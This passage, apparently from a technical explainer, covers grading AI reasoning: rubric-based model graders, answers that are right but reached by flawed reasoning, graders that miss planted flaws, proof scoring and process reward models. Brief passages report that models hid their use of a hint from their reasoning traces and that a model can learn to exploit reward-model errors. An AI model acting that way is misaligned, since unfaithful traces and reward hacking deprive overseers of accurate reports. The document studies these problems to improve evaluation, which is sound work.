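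For the generic rubric in Quinn and colleagues' study, this gives 4 / (4 + 9 + 8), or 0.19. PaperBench's chosen grader, o3-mini, had an average F1 of 0.83 and cost about $66 per paper, while o1 reached 0.84 but cost $830. Random verdicts scored 0.49. Starace and colleagues treated the experts' verdicts as correct and didn't report how often experts agree with one another, so it is hard to know how close 0.83 is to the practical limit.

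The grader's accuracy also varied by type of item, with an F1 of 0.94 for matching results, 0.82 for running the code and 0.72 for judging whether the code was correct. Nearly all of o1's points came from the last type, where the grader was least accurate.

A broader comparison from the American policy research organization RAND, *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), tested five grading methods with five models on four sets of expert-graded work. It measured error as the average distance between the grader's score and the experts' score, as a share of the scale. The simplest method, putting the whole rubric in one prompt and asking for a score, was the most reliable. With this method, GPT-4.1 had an error of 13.4% on school essays, 12.0% on biology answers, 9.8% on responses to harmful requests and 3.8% on transcripts of agents ordering DNA.

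Dev and colleagues also compared GPT-4.1 with people who had no special expertise. Its error was about 3 percentage points lower than theirs on essays and 1.5 points lower on biology, though the biology difference could be due to chance. Only three people graded each set, so this is weak evidence about non-experts in general. The study left out reasoning models, and newer graders may do better.

One of their results seems to count against detailed rubrics. When a model split the rubric for harmful requests into smaller criteria, GPT-4.1's error rose from 9.8% to 23.5%. But *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) had a model grade each subgoal of an agent's task separately and found kappas of 0.84 to 0.92 with a human rater. The results may differ because the criteria came from different sources. In the RAND study, a model divided a rubric written for one overall judgment, and an optimization program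 set the weights using artificial examples. A subgoal such as "the refund was issued" is already a separate fact that a grader can look for. The RAND result is a good reason not to split an overall judgment automatically, but it provides little evidence about checkpoints that experts wrote for a particular task. Dev and colleagues advise benchmark developers to validate their graders against experts in the field before using them.

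### When a different grader changes the winner

*Bank-World* shows that two graders can usually agree and still rank different systems first. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 graded the same 800 attempts at its multi-turn tasks, in which agents work with a simulated bank employee. The table shows each system's mean score under each grader.

| System | Graded by GPT-6.1 Sol | Graded by Claude Opus 5.5 |
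|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.538 | 0.566 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.510 | 0.571 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.439 | 0.465 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.426 | 0.422 |

The leading model changes from Opus 5.5 to Gemini when Opus does the grading instead of GPT-6.1 Sol. The graders agreed on 96.4% of the criteria they judged, with a kappa of 0.884. Even a few disagreements can have a large effect, because changing one verdict on a mandatory requirement can shift a score by almost a full point.

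The differences between systems on these tasks were small enough to be chance under either grader, so Opus 5.5 and Gemini are best treated as tied on mean score. The change of leader isn't a reason to distrust every result in the benchmark, because Opus 5.5 kept the highest full-pass rate under both graders and the order of the systems on the single-turn tasks didn't change.

Both graders were also contestants, so they could have favored themselves. The scores show no obvious sign of this. Opus's grading raised Gemini's score by more than Opus's own, and GPT-6.1 Sol gave itself a lower score than Opus gave it. But one grader may be more lenient than the other, so the comparison can't rule out favoritism.

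High agreement between graders also doesn't make them right. In *Bank-World*, both graders read the same records of each attempt, and 97.5% of the multi-turn records had been shortened to fit. If the missing text contained evidence of a mistake, both could overlook it and still agree. Both also graded 14 constructed cases with known verdicts correctly, but these cases covered only a few kinds of error. Before naming a winner, evaluators should regrade the saved attempts with a second model and ask experts to check some of the verdicts the two graders agree on, as well as those they disagree on.

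## Finding correct answers reached by faulty reasoning

A model grader may credit faulty reasoning because the final answer is right, and a checker that reads only the answer always will. How much this matters depends on the share of right answers reached by faulty reasoning, which studies have put anywhere from almost none to more than half.

### Right answers and sound reasoning

An answer can be right or wrong, and the reasoning behind it can be sound or unsound.

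| | Sound reasoning | Unsound reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | The problem is solved | An unsound pass |
| Wrong answer | A slip in reporting the answer, or a wrong reference answer | An ordinary failure |

This invented solution to the equation 10 − (x − 3) = 10 is an unsound pass:

1. Remove the brackets: 10 − x − 3 = 10.
2. Simplify: 7 − x = 10.
3. Solve for x: x = 10 − 7 = 3.

The answer is right, but step 1 should give 10 − x + 3, and the equation in step 2 actually gives x = −3. The two sign errors cancel. If the right-hand side were 12, the same method would give 5 instead of the correct answer, 1, so a model that reasons this way could easily fail on a slightly different problem.

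Sound reasoning with a wrong answer is rare. For *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), experts checked thousands of mathematics solutions and found this combination in fewer than 1% of them. Attempt B at the sales task comes close, because its calculation gives the right interval but its final answer is a different one.

### Estimating how many passes are unsound

To estimate how often passing solutions contain faulty reasoning, a team can draw a random sample of solutions that passed the checker and have experts read every step. Uesato and colleagues call this rate the trace error. If 12 of 100 sampled solutions are unsound, the estimate is 12%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 20%. A system that passed on 70% of the problems would then have solved about 62% of them soundly (0.70 × 0.88).

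Experts often find this work hard. Zheng and colleagues recruited people with doctoral-level mathematics, but even they hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve a problem. The team therefore gave them reference solutions. Three experts read each solution and marked the first wrong step, if there was one. They stopped there because it is often unclear whether a later step that builds on a mistake counts as correct. If the three disagreed, the team added a fourth expert and then a fifth until three agreed. The team discarded about 30% of solutions because three experts never agreed on them.

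### How the rate varies

*ProcessBench* used solutions that 12 open models wrote for four sets of problems. The table shows how many of the solutions with right answers contained a flawed step.

| Problem set | Level | Right answers checked | With a flawed step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School word problems | 200 | 3.5% |
| MATH | Competition | 500 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | Olympiad | 500 | 32.2% |
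| Omni-MATH | Olympiad | 500 | 51.8% |

The rate rose with difficulty for every model. These models date from 2024, so the figures are weak evidence of how often current models make such mistakes. The experts also counted a missing justification as a flaw, so many of the 51.8% may contain gaps rather than false statements. But the discards probably made the rates too low, because experts agreed less readily about flawed solutions than about sound ones.

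Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found even higher rates in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, for which they commissioned 200 new problems from olympiad medalists. The answer to each problem is either the best constant in an inequality or the relation between two expressions, so a checker can grade it. Four model graders then each checked the steps for one type of flaw: generalizing from a few examples, skipping a step, using approximate numbers, or miscalculating.

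| Model | Right answer | Right answer and sound steps | Share of right answers with a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini | 71.5% | 6.0% | 92% |
| o1 | 62.5% | 8.0% | 87% |
| o3-mini | 62.5% | 9.5% | 85% |
| o3 | 37.0% | 21.0% | 43% |

Grok 3 mini gave nearly twice as many right answers as o3, but o3 gave more than three times as many sound solutions. Skipped steps were the most common flaw, appearing in 85% of all solutions on average. These percentages are uncertain because the step graders matched human labels on only 71% to 96% of a small test set, and the grader for miscalculations was the least accurate. GPT-5 later got 66.5% of answers right and 47.0% right with sound steps, so about 29% of its right answers still had flawed reasoning.

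Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* that right answers with faulty reasoning were extremely rare on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition math problems. But when models judged which of two responses was better, the models often picked the correct one for bad reasons. The rate was 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a small model trained as a judge.

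Both results depend on how the team measured the reasoning. On the pairs, they compared each model's criticisms with a person's, so a valid criticism that the person didn't make could count as a flaw. On MATH-500, Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the solutions, and model graders often miss flawed reasoning when the final answer is right. That could explain part of the difference between the MATH-500 result and the 18.8% that experts found on similar problems.

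### Why some tasks produce more unsound passes

Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of possible answers. A model that guesses between two answers will be right half the time, whereas a guessed number is almost always wrong.

Suppose a model solves a share s of problems soundly and guesses on the rest, with a chance g that each guess is right. The share of its passes that are unsound is then

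unsound share = (1 − s) × g / (s + (1 − s) × g)

| Problems solved soundly | Two options | Six options | 1,000 equally likely answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 2% | 0.01% |
| 50% | 33% | 14% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 82% | 60% | 0.9% |

The share of correct answers reached by faulty reasoning rises when answers are easier to guess and when problems are harder. This fits the comparison between MATH-500 and the pairs, but random guessing can't explain the high rates on olympiad problems with open-ended answers.

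The inequality results suggest that an answer can be easy to guess either because there are few options or because a shortcut leads to it. Problems about relations have only six options, while those about constants allow any number, yet about 91% of right answers on constants had flawed reasoning, compared with about 86% on relations. A model can often find the best constant by setting all the variables equal and checking a few other values, which gives the right number without a proof.

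Test writers can remove some of these shortcuts by replacing multiple-choice questions with open ones and choosing problems where the obvious guess is wrong. They can also ask several related questions, since a shortcut that works on one may fail on the next.

### How well graders spot planted flaws

Reading steps only helps if the grader notices the flaws. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, tested this with a dataset called VAIR, for "Valid-Answer-Invalid-Reasoning". They took mathematics problems with good solutions and made 1,001 flawed versions that kept the original answer. The flaws were of four kinds:

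- **Missing premises:** they deleted a fact from the question, so the solution relies on information that it was never given.
- **Missing reasoning:** they removed an essential step.
- **Shuffled reasoning:** they put the steps in random order.
- **Circular reasoning:** a language model rewrote the solution so that it asserts the answer in academic-sounding language without deriving it.

Nine reasoning models graded each solution from 0 to 3, where 3 means entirely correct. A grader succeeded on a flawed solution if it gave a score below 3. The models also solved the original problems and graded two control sets, one with sound reasoning and right answers, the other with unsound reasoning and wrong answers.

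All nine solved at least 94.7% of the problems. They gave full marks to at least 90.5% of the sound solutions and marked down at least 97.4% of the solutions with wrong answers. They did much worse on flawed solutions with right answers.

| Grader | Flawed solutions with right answers that it marked down |
|---|---|
| o1 | 25.2% |
| GPT-5 | 51.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 53.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.9% |
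| Claude Fable 5 | 83.4% |
| People | 74.5% |

The human figure comes from 195 Americans with at least a secondary education. Each attempted three problems and graded nine solutions, using the same instructions as the models. They solved 80.8% of the problems, only 6.3 percentage points more than the share of flaws they caught.

The comparison with the models is not quite fair. People graded only school-level problems, while the models also graded harder competition problems and did worse on those. People were also stricter, marking down 16.9% of the sound solutions, while no model marked down more than 9.5%. This strictness may account for some of their success, but GPT-5's weakness is too large to explain this way. Fable 5 did better than people on both the flawed and the sound solutions.

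Process reward models (PRMs), which are trained to score individual steps, had the same problem. Sun and colleagues tested three PRMs and Jev, a model that judges whole solutions. The four caught between 41.6% and 67.8% of the flaws. One PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, detected 93.8% of the unsound solutions with wrong answers but only 67.8% of those with right answers. It caught 49% of the missing steps, perhaps because each remaining step looked valid on its own.

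All the graders had trouble spotting missing steps, and people did little better than chance. This may partly reflect disagreement about how much a solution has to spell out. A teacher might reasonably give full marks to a student who skips a simple subtraction. The grading instructions warned about "logical leaps", but none of their six examples gave a missing step as the reason for a low grade. The failures on circular reasoning are harder to excuse. GPT-6 Astra gave full marks to one circular solution after crediting the student with an equation the student never wrote.

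### Why a right answer misleads graders

Sun and colleagues suggest that models often solve the problem themselves and accept the steps when the answer matches their own. They looked for evidence in three places.

The first was the graders' own reasoning traces. Another model classified each trace by whether the grader had solved the problem independently or followed the student's steps, and by how it treated the flaw. Graders often solved the problem first, then overlooked the flaw or made an unsupported assumption that excused it. In one case, the student left out the step that used a distance of 15 miles, and DeepSeek R1 assumed the student had done it "internally". But the classifications are rough, since they matched a person's on only about three quarters of 100 traces.

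The second was the models' activations, the numbers they compute internally as they read and write. The team trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from these whether a solution was sound. In GPT-oss-20B, an open model, the probe was about 89% accurate on solutions that the model had graded correctly. When the model went on to accept a flawed solution, the probe's estimated probability that the solution was sound started near 50% and rose above 80% as the model reasoned, so in these cases more reasoning moved the model towards the wrong verdict.

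The third was an experiment that changed only the answer. The team took flawed solutions that four open models had accepted and added 1 to each final answer. The models then rejected between 50% and 87% of them. The team got similar results when they left the text unchanged and replaced only the activations for the answer with those for the wrong answer.

This experiment is the best evidence that the answer affects the verdict, but it doesn't prove that graders solve the problem first. Adding 1 to the answer also makes it contradict the previous step, so a grader could catch the error just by following the steps. The evidence that graders solve the problem themselves comes mainly from the traces.

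One way to reduce the effect is to hide the answer from the grader. In *What Defines Good Reasoning in LLMs?* (Do, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), models graded each step after seeing only the question and the earlier steps. On competition problems, GPT-4o's agreement with human labels of correctness rose from 82.1% when it graded the whole solution at once to 92.2% with this method. The method made much less difference to judgments of whether a step was relevant or followed from earlier ones. A strong grader could still work out the answer for itself, and the study didn't test the method on VAIR.

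Another option is to give each grader one flaw to look for. Sheng and colleagues chose this approach because a single general grader agreed poorly with people on the inequality solutions.

Teams that use a model to estimate how many passing solutions rest on faulty reasoning should first measure what share of planted flaws it catches. They can then correct the estimate in the same way as an observed pass rate. If the model flags 12% of passing solutions, catches half of the flawed ones and wrongly flags 2% of the sound ones, the corrected share of flawed solutions is (0.12 − 0.02) / (0.50 − 0.02), or about 21%. The correction assumes that planted flaws are as easy to catch as natural ones, so experts should still read some of the solutions.

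### Grading whole proofs

A proof consists of its reasoning, so there is no separate answer to check. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) scores each of its six proofs from 0 to 7 in whole points. MathArena, a project that tests models on recent competitions, had human judges use the same scale to grade models' solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad.

*PACE* (2026), which describes an AI agent for research mathematics, explains what the scores mean in its own version of the scale.

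| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | No confirmed result that addresses the task |
| 1–2 | Some correct observations, but the question remains open |
| 3–4 | A substantial partial result, with an essential part missing |
| 5–6 | The main result, with small gaps that can be repaired |
| 7 | A complete and correct solution |

The grader gives one overall score instead of adding up points for separate parts. The criteria for each problem are fixed before anyone sees the proofs, and any valid method can earn full marks. A score of 3 or 4 doesn't mean half the proof is done, because the missing part may be the hardest.

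The *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) uses a stricter standard, giving 7 points only to a complete argument and 0 if any essential step lacks a proof. A second model audited each proof, and three past IMO medalists reviewed the audits. Under this standard, Claude Fable 5 solved all six problems of the 2026 IMO.

Official graders gave another system's proofs at the same contest 30 of 42 points, one above the gold-medal cutoff, according to *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026). The system received full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two. Two separate sets of model graders had credited both of those one-point proofs, so model graders can still overrate olympiad proofs.

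IMO-ProofBench, the proof-writing part of IMO-Bench, has a basic and an advanced problem set. As of March 2026, Wizwand's leaderboard of published results, *Mathematical Proof on IMO-ProofBench*, lists Aletheia first on the advanced set with 91.9%. DeepSeek-Math-V2 scored 99% on the basic set but 61.9% on the advanced one, so a combined average would hide most of its weakness on advanced problems.

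Grading solutions to research problems requires referees who know the field. For *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues collected ten problems that mathematicians had solved but not published. Four AI systems produced 39 solutions, and 30 experts met at Harvard in June 2026 to review them. Two or three referees reviewed each solution without knowing which system wrote it. The possible ratings were essentially flawless, minor revisions needed, major revisions needed, and rejected, and the first two counted as passes.

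Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing submission. *ProofCouncil* (2026) describes the best system, which passed on six. Pass/fail grading would treat its four failures alike, although one was a partial solution that needed major revisions, two were rejected, and a technical fault prevented the fourth submission.

Some proofs were also close to the line between pass and fail, so Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, gives the best system six or seven passes and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro four or five. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) used the referees' reports to build a test for graders. After dropping one system whose proofs had many errors, it kept only the proofs on which the referees agreed. That left 16 of about 30, which suggests that even experts can often disagree about research proofs.

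The referees noted that AI systems tended to explain routine parts in detail and pass quickly over the hardest steps, sometimes appealing to "standard arguments" or citing papers that don't contain the claimed result. A grader with limited time to check a long argument should therefore start with the hardest step and its citations.

According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), an incorrect solution in the third batch, in October 2026, could score below zero, while a blank or an openly partial result scored zero for correctness. The penalty accounts for the time referees spend on a bad proof. The paper advises against pooling the second and third batches into a single success rate because both the problems and the scoring changed.

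### When the written trace is not the real reasoning

All of these methods grade what the model wrote, which may differ from how it reached the answer. *Unspoken Hints* (Marioriyad, Adim and colleagues, 2025) tested this by putting the answer in the prompt and checking whether the model's reasoning trace mentioned it. On problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 17.5% without a hint to 70.8% when the prompt included the right answer, labelled as restricted data. Only 3.1% of the traces with this hint mentioned it.

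The hint clearly influenced many of these answers, but someone reading the traces would rarely have known. Gemini 2 Flash also improved without mentioning simple hints, although both models mentioned hints more often when they had to work out the answer from a formula. These models are old, so the exact rates may not apply to current ones.

*Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, a September 2026 survey by Cai, Wang and colleagues, cautions that a trace can show parts of a model's reasoning process without recording it faithfully. Outsiders can't read the full traces of some commercial models, so Sun and colleagues had to classify summaries supplied by the developers. Those summaries may leave out the step that mattered.

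A mathematician who only needs a valid proof can rely on a careful check of the text, because the proof's validity doesn't depend on how the model found it. But a sound trace is weaker evidence that the model will solve other problems, because the model may have found the answer by a shortcut and written the argument afterwards. Evaluators can test for shortcuts by removing suspected hints or changing the numbers in the problem, then running the model again.

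## Building a process reward model

Experts can't read every step of every solution, so developers train process reward models (PRMs) to score the steps. A PRM's scores depend on its training labels, which in turn depend on how the developers define a step, what they want a score to mean, and who or what labels the steps.

### Splitting a solution into steps

The simplest way to split a solution into steps is to start a new step at every blank line. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) used this rule to train PRMs for Qwen, Alibaba's family of language models. The rule is easy to apply but produces uneven steps. When Zheng and colleagues built ProcessBench, they found that some solutions had a blank line after almost every fragment, while others packed several deductions into one paragraph. They removed all the line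 breaks and had a language model insert new ones between complete steps. This altered the text of fewer than 0.5% of solutions, and they dropped any whose final answer changed.

Long steps are cheaper to label, but a low score on one doesn't show which of its claims is wrong. Very short steps may be too incomplete to judge. Splitting solutions the same way in training and in use also makes sense, since a PRM trained on whole paragraphs may score fragments poorly.

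Developers also have to decide how to label the steps after a mistake, which may be valid algebra applied to a wrong number. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) follows the usual practice of labeling steps only up to the first error. *AutoPRM* (2024) instead marks every later step as incorrect, which is simpler but penalizes solutions that later correct the mistake.

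### Three meanings of a step score

A step score can measure whether the step is correct, the chance of reaching the right answer after it (reachability), or how much the step improved that chance (progress).

In an invented example, a question asks for the area of a garden that has a perimeter of 20 meters and is 2 meters longer than it is wide. The right answer is 24 square meters. To measure reachability, a model continues the solution eight times from the end of each step. Six of eight attempts from the question alone reach the right answer, so reachability begins at 0.75.

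| Step | Correct? | Continuations that reach 24 | Reachability | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Call the width w, so the length is w + 2. | Yes | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | +0.125 |
| 2. The area is w(w + 2). | Yes | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 0 |
| 3. The perimeter is 2w + 2(w + 2) = 20, so 4w + 2 = 20. | No | 2 of 8 | 0.25 | −0.625 |
| 4. That gives w = 4.5 and a perimeter of 22, so the equation must be 4w + 4 = 20. Then w = 4 and the area is 24. | Yes | 8 of 8 | 1 | +0.75 |

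Step 2 is correct and leaves the answer within reach, but it makes no progress. Step 3 is wrong, but its reachability is above zero because two continuations corrected the error. Step 4 makes the most progress, but only because it corrects the error in step 3.

The best meaning for a step's score depends on how the score will be used. Correctness suits someone who wants to find mistakes, and reachability suits a search that must decide which half-finished solution to continue. Progress doesn't credit a step for the quality of earlier ones, which makes it attractive as a training reward. Developers can also combine these meanings. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (Lee, Hong and Lee, 2026) describes a 2024 method that adds a progress score to a reachability score.

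In systems that search documents while they reason, a step may be logical but rest on a passage that doesn't support it. *PRO-Step* (2026) therefore trains a PRM to check both the logic and the evidence.

Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, define a score that can recover after a repair. Their PRM estimates the chance b that a step breaks a sound solution and the chance r that it repairs a broken one. If p is the probability that the solution was sound before the step, then

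new p = p × (1 − b) + (1 − p) × r

Suppose p is 0.95 after step 2 of the garden problem. If the PRM gives step 3 a break chance of 0.8 and a repair chance of 0.1, p falls to about 0.20. If step 4 has a break chance of 0.02 and a repair chance of 0.9, p rises to about 0.92. A model that often corrects itself needs a score that can recover in this way, because its solutions can contain an early mistake and still end in a sound argument.

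### Labels from people

The best-known set of human step labels is PRM800K, which OpenAI released in 2023. It has about 800,000 labels for steps that a language model wrote while solving competition problems.

Such labels are expensive. In *LSR-Ben*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three annotators check each solution and paid each annotator $2 for about 10 minutes of work. At that rate, labeling their final set of 3,595 solutions would have cost about $21,600, not counting the solutions they discarded. These annotators had bachelor's degrees, and experts who can check olympiad mathematics would probably charge more.

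People also disagree about where a solution first goes wrong. In ProcessBench, the first three experts all agreed on 47.8% of the flawed solutions to the hardest problems, compared with 95.9% of the sound solutions to school problems.

### Labels from rollouts

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the annotators with rollouts. Their method needs only the question, its reference answer and a language model to continue the solution:

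1. Cut the solution off after the step to be labeled.
2. Have the model finish it several times, usually eight.
3. Compare each final answer with the reference.
4. Turn the number of right answers into a label.

In the garden example, two of the eight continuations from step 3 reach 24, so the step gets 2/8 = 0.25. This fraction is called a soft label. The alternative is a hard label, which is 1 if any continuation succeeds and 0 if none does, so step 3 would get a 1 even though it is wrong.

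A soft label of 0.25 is also imprecise. With only eight continuations, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 0.07 to 0.59.

Hard labels can be wrong in either direction. Suppose a step is wrong, but each continuation has a 10% chance of recovering from it. With eight continuations, there is a 57% chance (1 − 0.9^8) that at least one recovers and the step is labeled correct. Now suppose a step is right, but the rest of the problem is so hard that each continuation succeeds only 10% of the time. There is a 43% chance that all eight fail and the step is labeled incorrect.

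With more continuations, a correct step is less likely to fail through bad luck, but a wrong step is more likely to pass. The wrong step above would pass 34% of the time with four continuations and 81% of the time with 16. This is consistent with what Wang and colleagues found when they compared hard labels with their own hand labels for 160 steps. Hard labels from four continuations were right 86% of the time, but accuracy fell as they added more. The steps came from school problems, so the result is weak evidence about accuracy on harder ones.

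The labels also depend on the model that writes the continuations. A stronger model is less likely to fail after a correct step, but it may also recover from more wrong steps. Today's reasoning models often check their own work, so many wrong steps could get a hard label of 1.

### Labels from a model grader

A language model can also read the solution and judge each step directly. Zhang and colleagues labeled the same 860,000 solutions twice, once with rollouts and once with a model grader, then trained one PRM on each set of labels and a third on PRM800K. The table shows each PRM's score out of 100 for finding the first wrong step on ProcessBench, and how often the solution it picked from eight had the right answer.

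| Source of labels | Training solutions | ProcessBench score | Right answers when picking from eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Model grader | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Human labels were clearly best for finding mistakes, even though they covered less than a third as many solutions. But the human-labeled solutions came from a different model, which may explain part of the difference. The rollout labels and the grader's labels covered the same solutions, so the comparison between those two is cleaner.

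The rollout-trained PRM did especially badly on hard problems. It accepted only 41.3% of the sound solutions to olympiad problems, while the grader-trained PRM accepted 97.1%. This is what we would expect if many correct steps had received a 0 because every continuation from them failed.

The order reverses in the last column, but the differences there are at most one percentage point, and all three PRMs did slightly worse than a majority vote among the eight answers (66.2%). Picking solutions is also a poor test of error-finding because it counts only final answers. A PRM gets full credit for choosing a solution with unsound reasoning that happens to reach the right answer.

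Zhang and colleagues combined the two automatic methods by keeping a solution only if the rollouts and the grader put the first error in the same place, or both found no error. This kept about 40% of the 860,000 solutions. A PRM trained on them did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on the grader's labels for the full set, and much better than one trained on all the rollout labels. The filter probably helps because the two methods tend to fail for different reasons. A grader can overlook a subtle mistake that makes every continuation fail, but it can also catch a wrong step that rollouts miss because a continuation corrected it.

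The same study found that hard labels beat soft ones after this filtering. It also found that results got worse as the number of successful continuations required to call a step correct rose above one. A likely reason is that a stricter rule rejects even more of the correct steps on hard problems.

### Training and written checks

Training a PRM works like training an outcome reward model (ORM), but with a label for each step instead of one for the whole solution. If y_i is the label of step i, r_i is the PRM's score for it and n is the number of labeled steps, then

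loss = −(1/n) × sum over steps of [y_i log r_i + (1 − y_i) log(1 − r_i)]

Suppose the labels for the first three steps are 1, 1 and 0. A PRM that scores them 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 has a loss of 0.23. If it scores the third step 0.9 instead, the loss rises to 0.88, so training pushes that score down. The same formula works for soft labels such as 0.25.

In the most common design, developers take an existing language model and replace the part that predicts the next token with a small component that outputs a number. The number at the end of each step is that step's score. The PRM can score all the steps in a single pass over the solution, without generating any text.

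Other PRMs write out a check before they give a verdict. *PRO-Step* cites GenPRM as an example. On step 3 of the garden problem, such a model might expand 2w + 2(w + 2), get 4w + 4 and then mark the step incorrect. A developer can inspect the written check, and a model being trained can get an explanation along with the score.

Training data for these PRMs is harder to get because each example needs a written check as well as a label. *SPARE*, by Rizvi, Zhu and Gurevych, reports that two earlier projects, ThinkPRM and R-PRM, had a more capable model write the checks and kept those whose verdicts matched the human labels in PRM800K. This method reuses existing labels, so it doesn't help in a field that has none.

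Written checks also take time and computing power whenever the PRM is used, as Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Linking Process to Outcome*. A PRM that outputs only numbers is therefore the practical choice for ranking hundreds of solutions, while a written check is easier to justify when a person will act on the verdict. Neither kind is safe to trust blindly as a training reward, because a model can learn to exploit a PRM's errors instead of reasoning better, as *VeriGate* (2026) warns.

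### Combining the step scores

To choose between whole solutions, a developer has to turn each solution's step scores into one number. The table applies five rules for doing this to a solution whose four steps score 0.9, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.95, and to another that scores 0.75 on every step. The geometric mean is the nth root of the product of the n scores, so it doesn't fall just because a solution has more steps.

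| Rule | One weak step | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Product | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Geometric mean | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Mean | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Last step | 0.95 | 0.75 |

The mean and the last step rank the solution with the weak step above the other solution, and the other three rules rank it lower. If the 0.4 marks a real error, the three good scores mask it in the mean.

The right rule for combining step scores depends on what the scores mean. If each score estimates whether a step is correct, the minimum or the product makes sense, because a single bad step can ruin the argument. A reachability score already reflects everything up to that point, so multiplying several would count the same problem repeatedly, and the last score is a better summary. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the last score did work best for PRMs trained on rollouts, while the minimum and the product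 worked better for those trained on labels from people or a grader. Rizvi and colleagues, however, use the last score even though their labels describe correctness, so it is worth testing several rules on held-out problems.

*Linking Process to Outcome* defines each step's score as the estimated chance that the step avoids a fatal error, given that all the earlier steps did. The scores can therefore be multiplied to estimate the chance that the whole solution avoids one. Scores of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.98 would mean an 84% chance of a right answer.

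Multiplying step scores penalizes longer solutions when the scores are below 1. Four steps that each score 0.9 have a product of 0.66, and eight have a product of 0.43. Multiplying can also reward a solution for leaving out a necessary step, since removing a score below 1 raises the product if the other scores stay the same.

*StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026) tested whether this changes which solution wins. The October 2026 audit used seven scoring models and two sets of mathematics problems, with 32 solutions to each problem. Zheng deleted one step from a solution, had the models score the edited version, and substituted it for another candidate. The audit then recorded whether the winning solution changed under each rule.

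The product changed its choice more often than the geometric mean did in all 14 combinations of model and problem set. The difference averaged 9.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.5 to 10.9) and was statistically significant in 11 of the 14. The product also changed its choice more often than the minimum did, by 10.1 points, and more often than the last step did, by 12.7 points.

The effect was much smaller for the Qwen PRM, whose developers do use the product. In the cleanest version of the test, the model's choice changed on 12 of 397 school problems with the product and on 7 with the geometric mean. On competition problems, it changed on 17 and 11 of 302. These differences are small enough that they could be due to chance.

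Instability doesn't necessarily make the answers worse, either. On the unedited solutions, selecting with the Qwen PRM gave right answers to 447 of the 500 school problems under both rules. On the 500 competition problems, it gave 372 right answers with the product and 369 with the geometric mean. The two rules chose different solutions to 216 of the competition problems, but both solutions had the right answer in 149 of those. The audit therefore supports the geometric mean for a user who cares about complete arguments, but it doesn't show that switching would improve accuracy.

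Some uses don't require combining the step scores into one. In *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* (2026), the system finds the step with the lowest score and has the model rewrite its solution from there.

### What step labels cost

An outcome reward model (ORM) needs one answer check per solution. Labeling each step of a 10-step solution with eight rollouts takes 80 continuations, each with its own answer check, or 72 if the developers skip rollouts after the last step, when the solution is already complete. If every step is 50 tokens long and the continuations keep to the original length, labeling this 500-token solution requires generating 18,000 tokens.

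Duan and colleagues reduce the cost by labeling only the solutions for which their PRM's scores are uncertain. Their PRM has several output components, each of which scores every step. A capable reasoning model labels a solution if the average score isn't close to 0 or 1, or if the components' scores differ too much. In a test on 100,000 solutions, this halved the cost, and the resulting PRM scored as well on ProcessBench as one trained with every solution labeled.

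Duan and colleagues then applied the method to over a million solutions and kept about 60% of them for labeling. The resulting PRM scored 75.0 on ProcessBench, 1.5 points above Qwen's PRM of the same size, at an estimated 6% of the labeling cost. They had to estimate Qwen's cost because its training data isn't public. Most of the saving probably came from having a model read each solution instead of running rollouts from every step. If the skipped solutions would have cost as much to label as the rest, labeling every solution would still have cost only about 10% as much as Qwen's labels (6% / 0.6).

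SPARE uses the worked solutions that many training sets include. A language model compares each step with the relevant parts of the reference solution, explains its judgment and labels the step, all in one pass. Rizvi and colleagues report competitive results with 2.3 times fewer tokens than a method that searches through many continuations. On ProcessBench, their PRM needed about 16% as many training samples as the PRMs they compared it with. The method needs good worked solutions, so it can't be used for questions that come with only a final answer.

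Lee and colleagues avoid generating continuations at all. They measure how much a step changes the probability that a language model assigns to the right answer, compared with plausible wrong ones:

score = change in log probability of the right answer − average change in log probability of the wrong answers

Suppose a step raises the probability of the right answer from 0.1 to 0.4 and halves the probability of each wrong answer. With natural logarithms, its score is log 4 + log 2, or about 2.1. Labeling steps this way took 84% less time and generated 98% fewer tokens than using rollouts. A PRM trained on these labels scored 58.8 on PRMBench, a test of error-finding, compared with 38.8 for one trained on rollout labels for the same 80,000 solutions.

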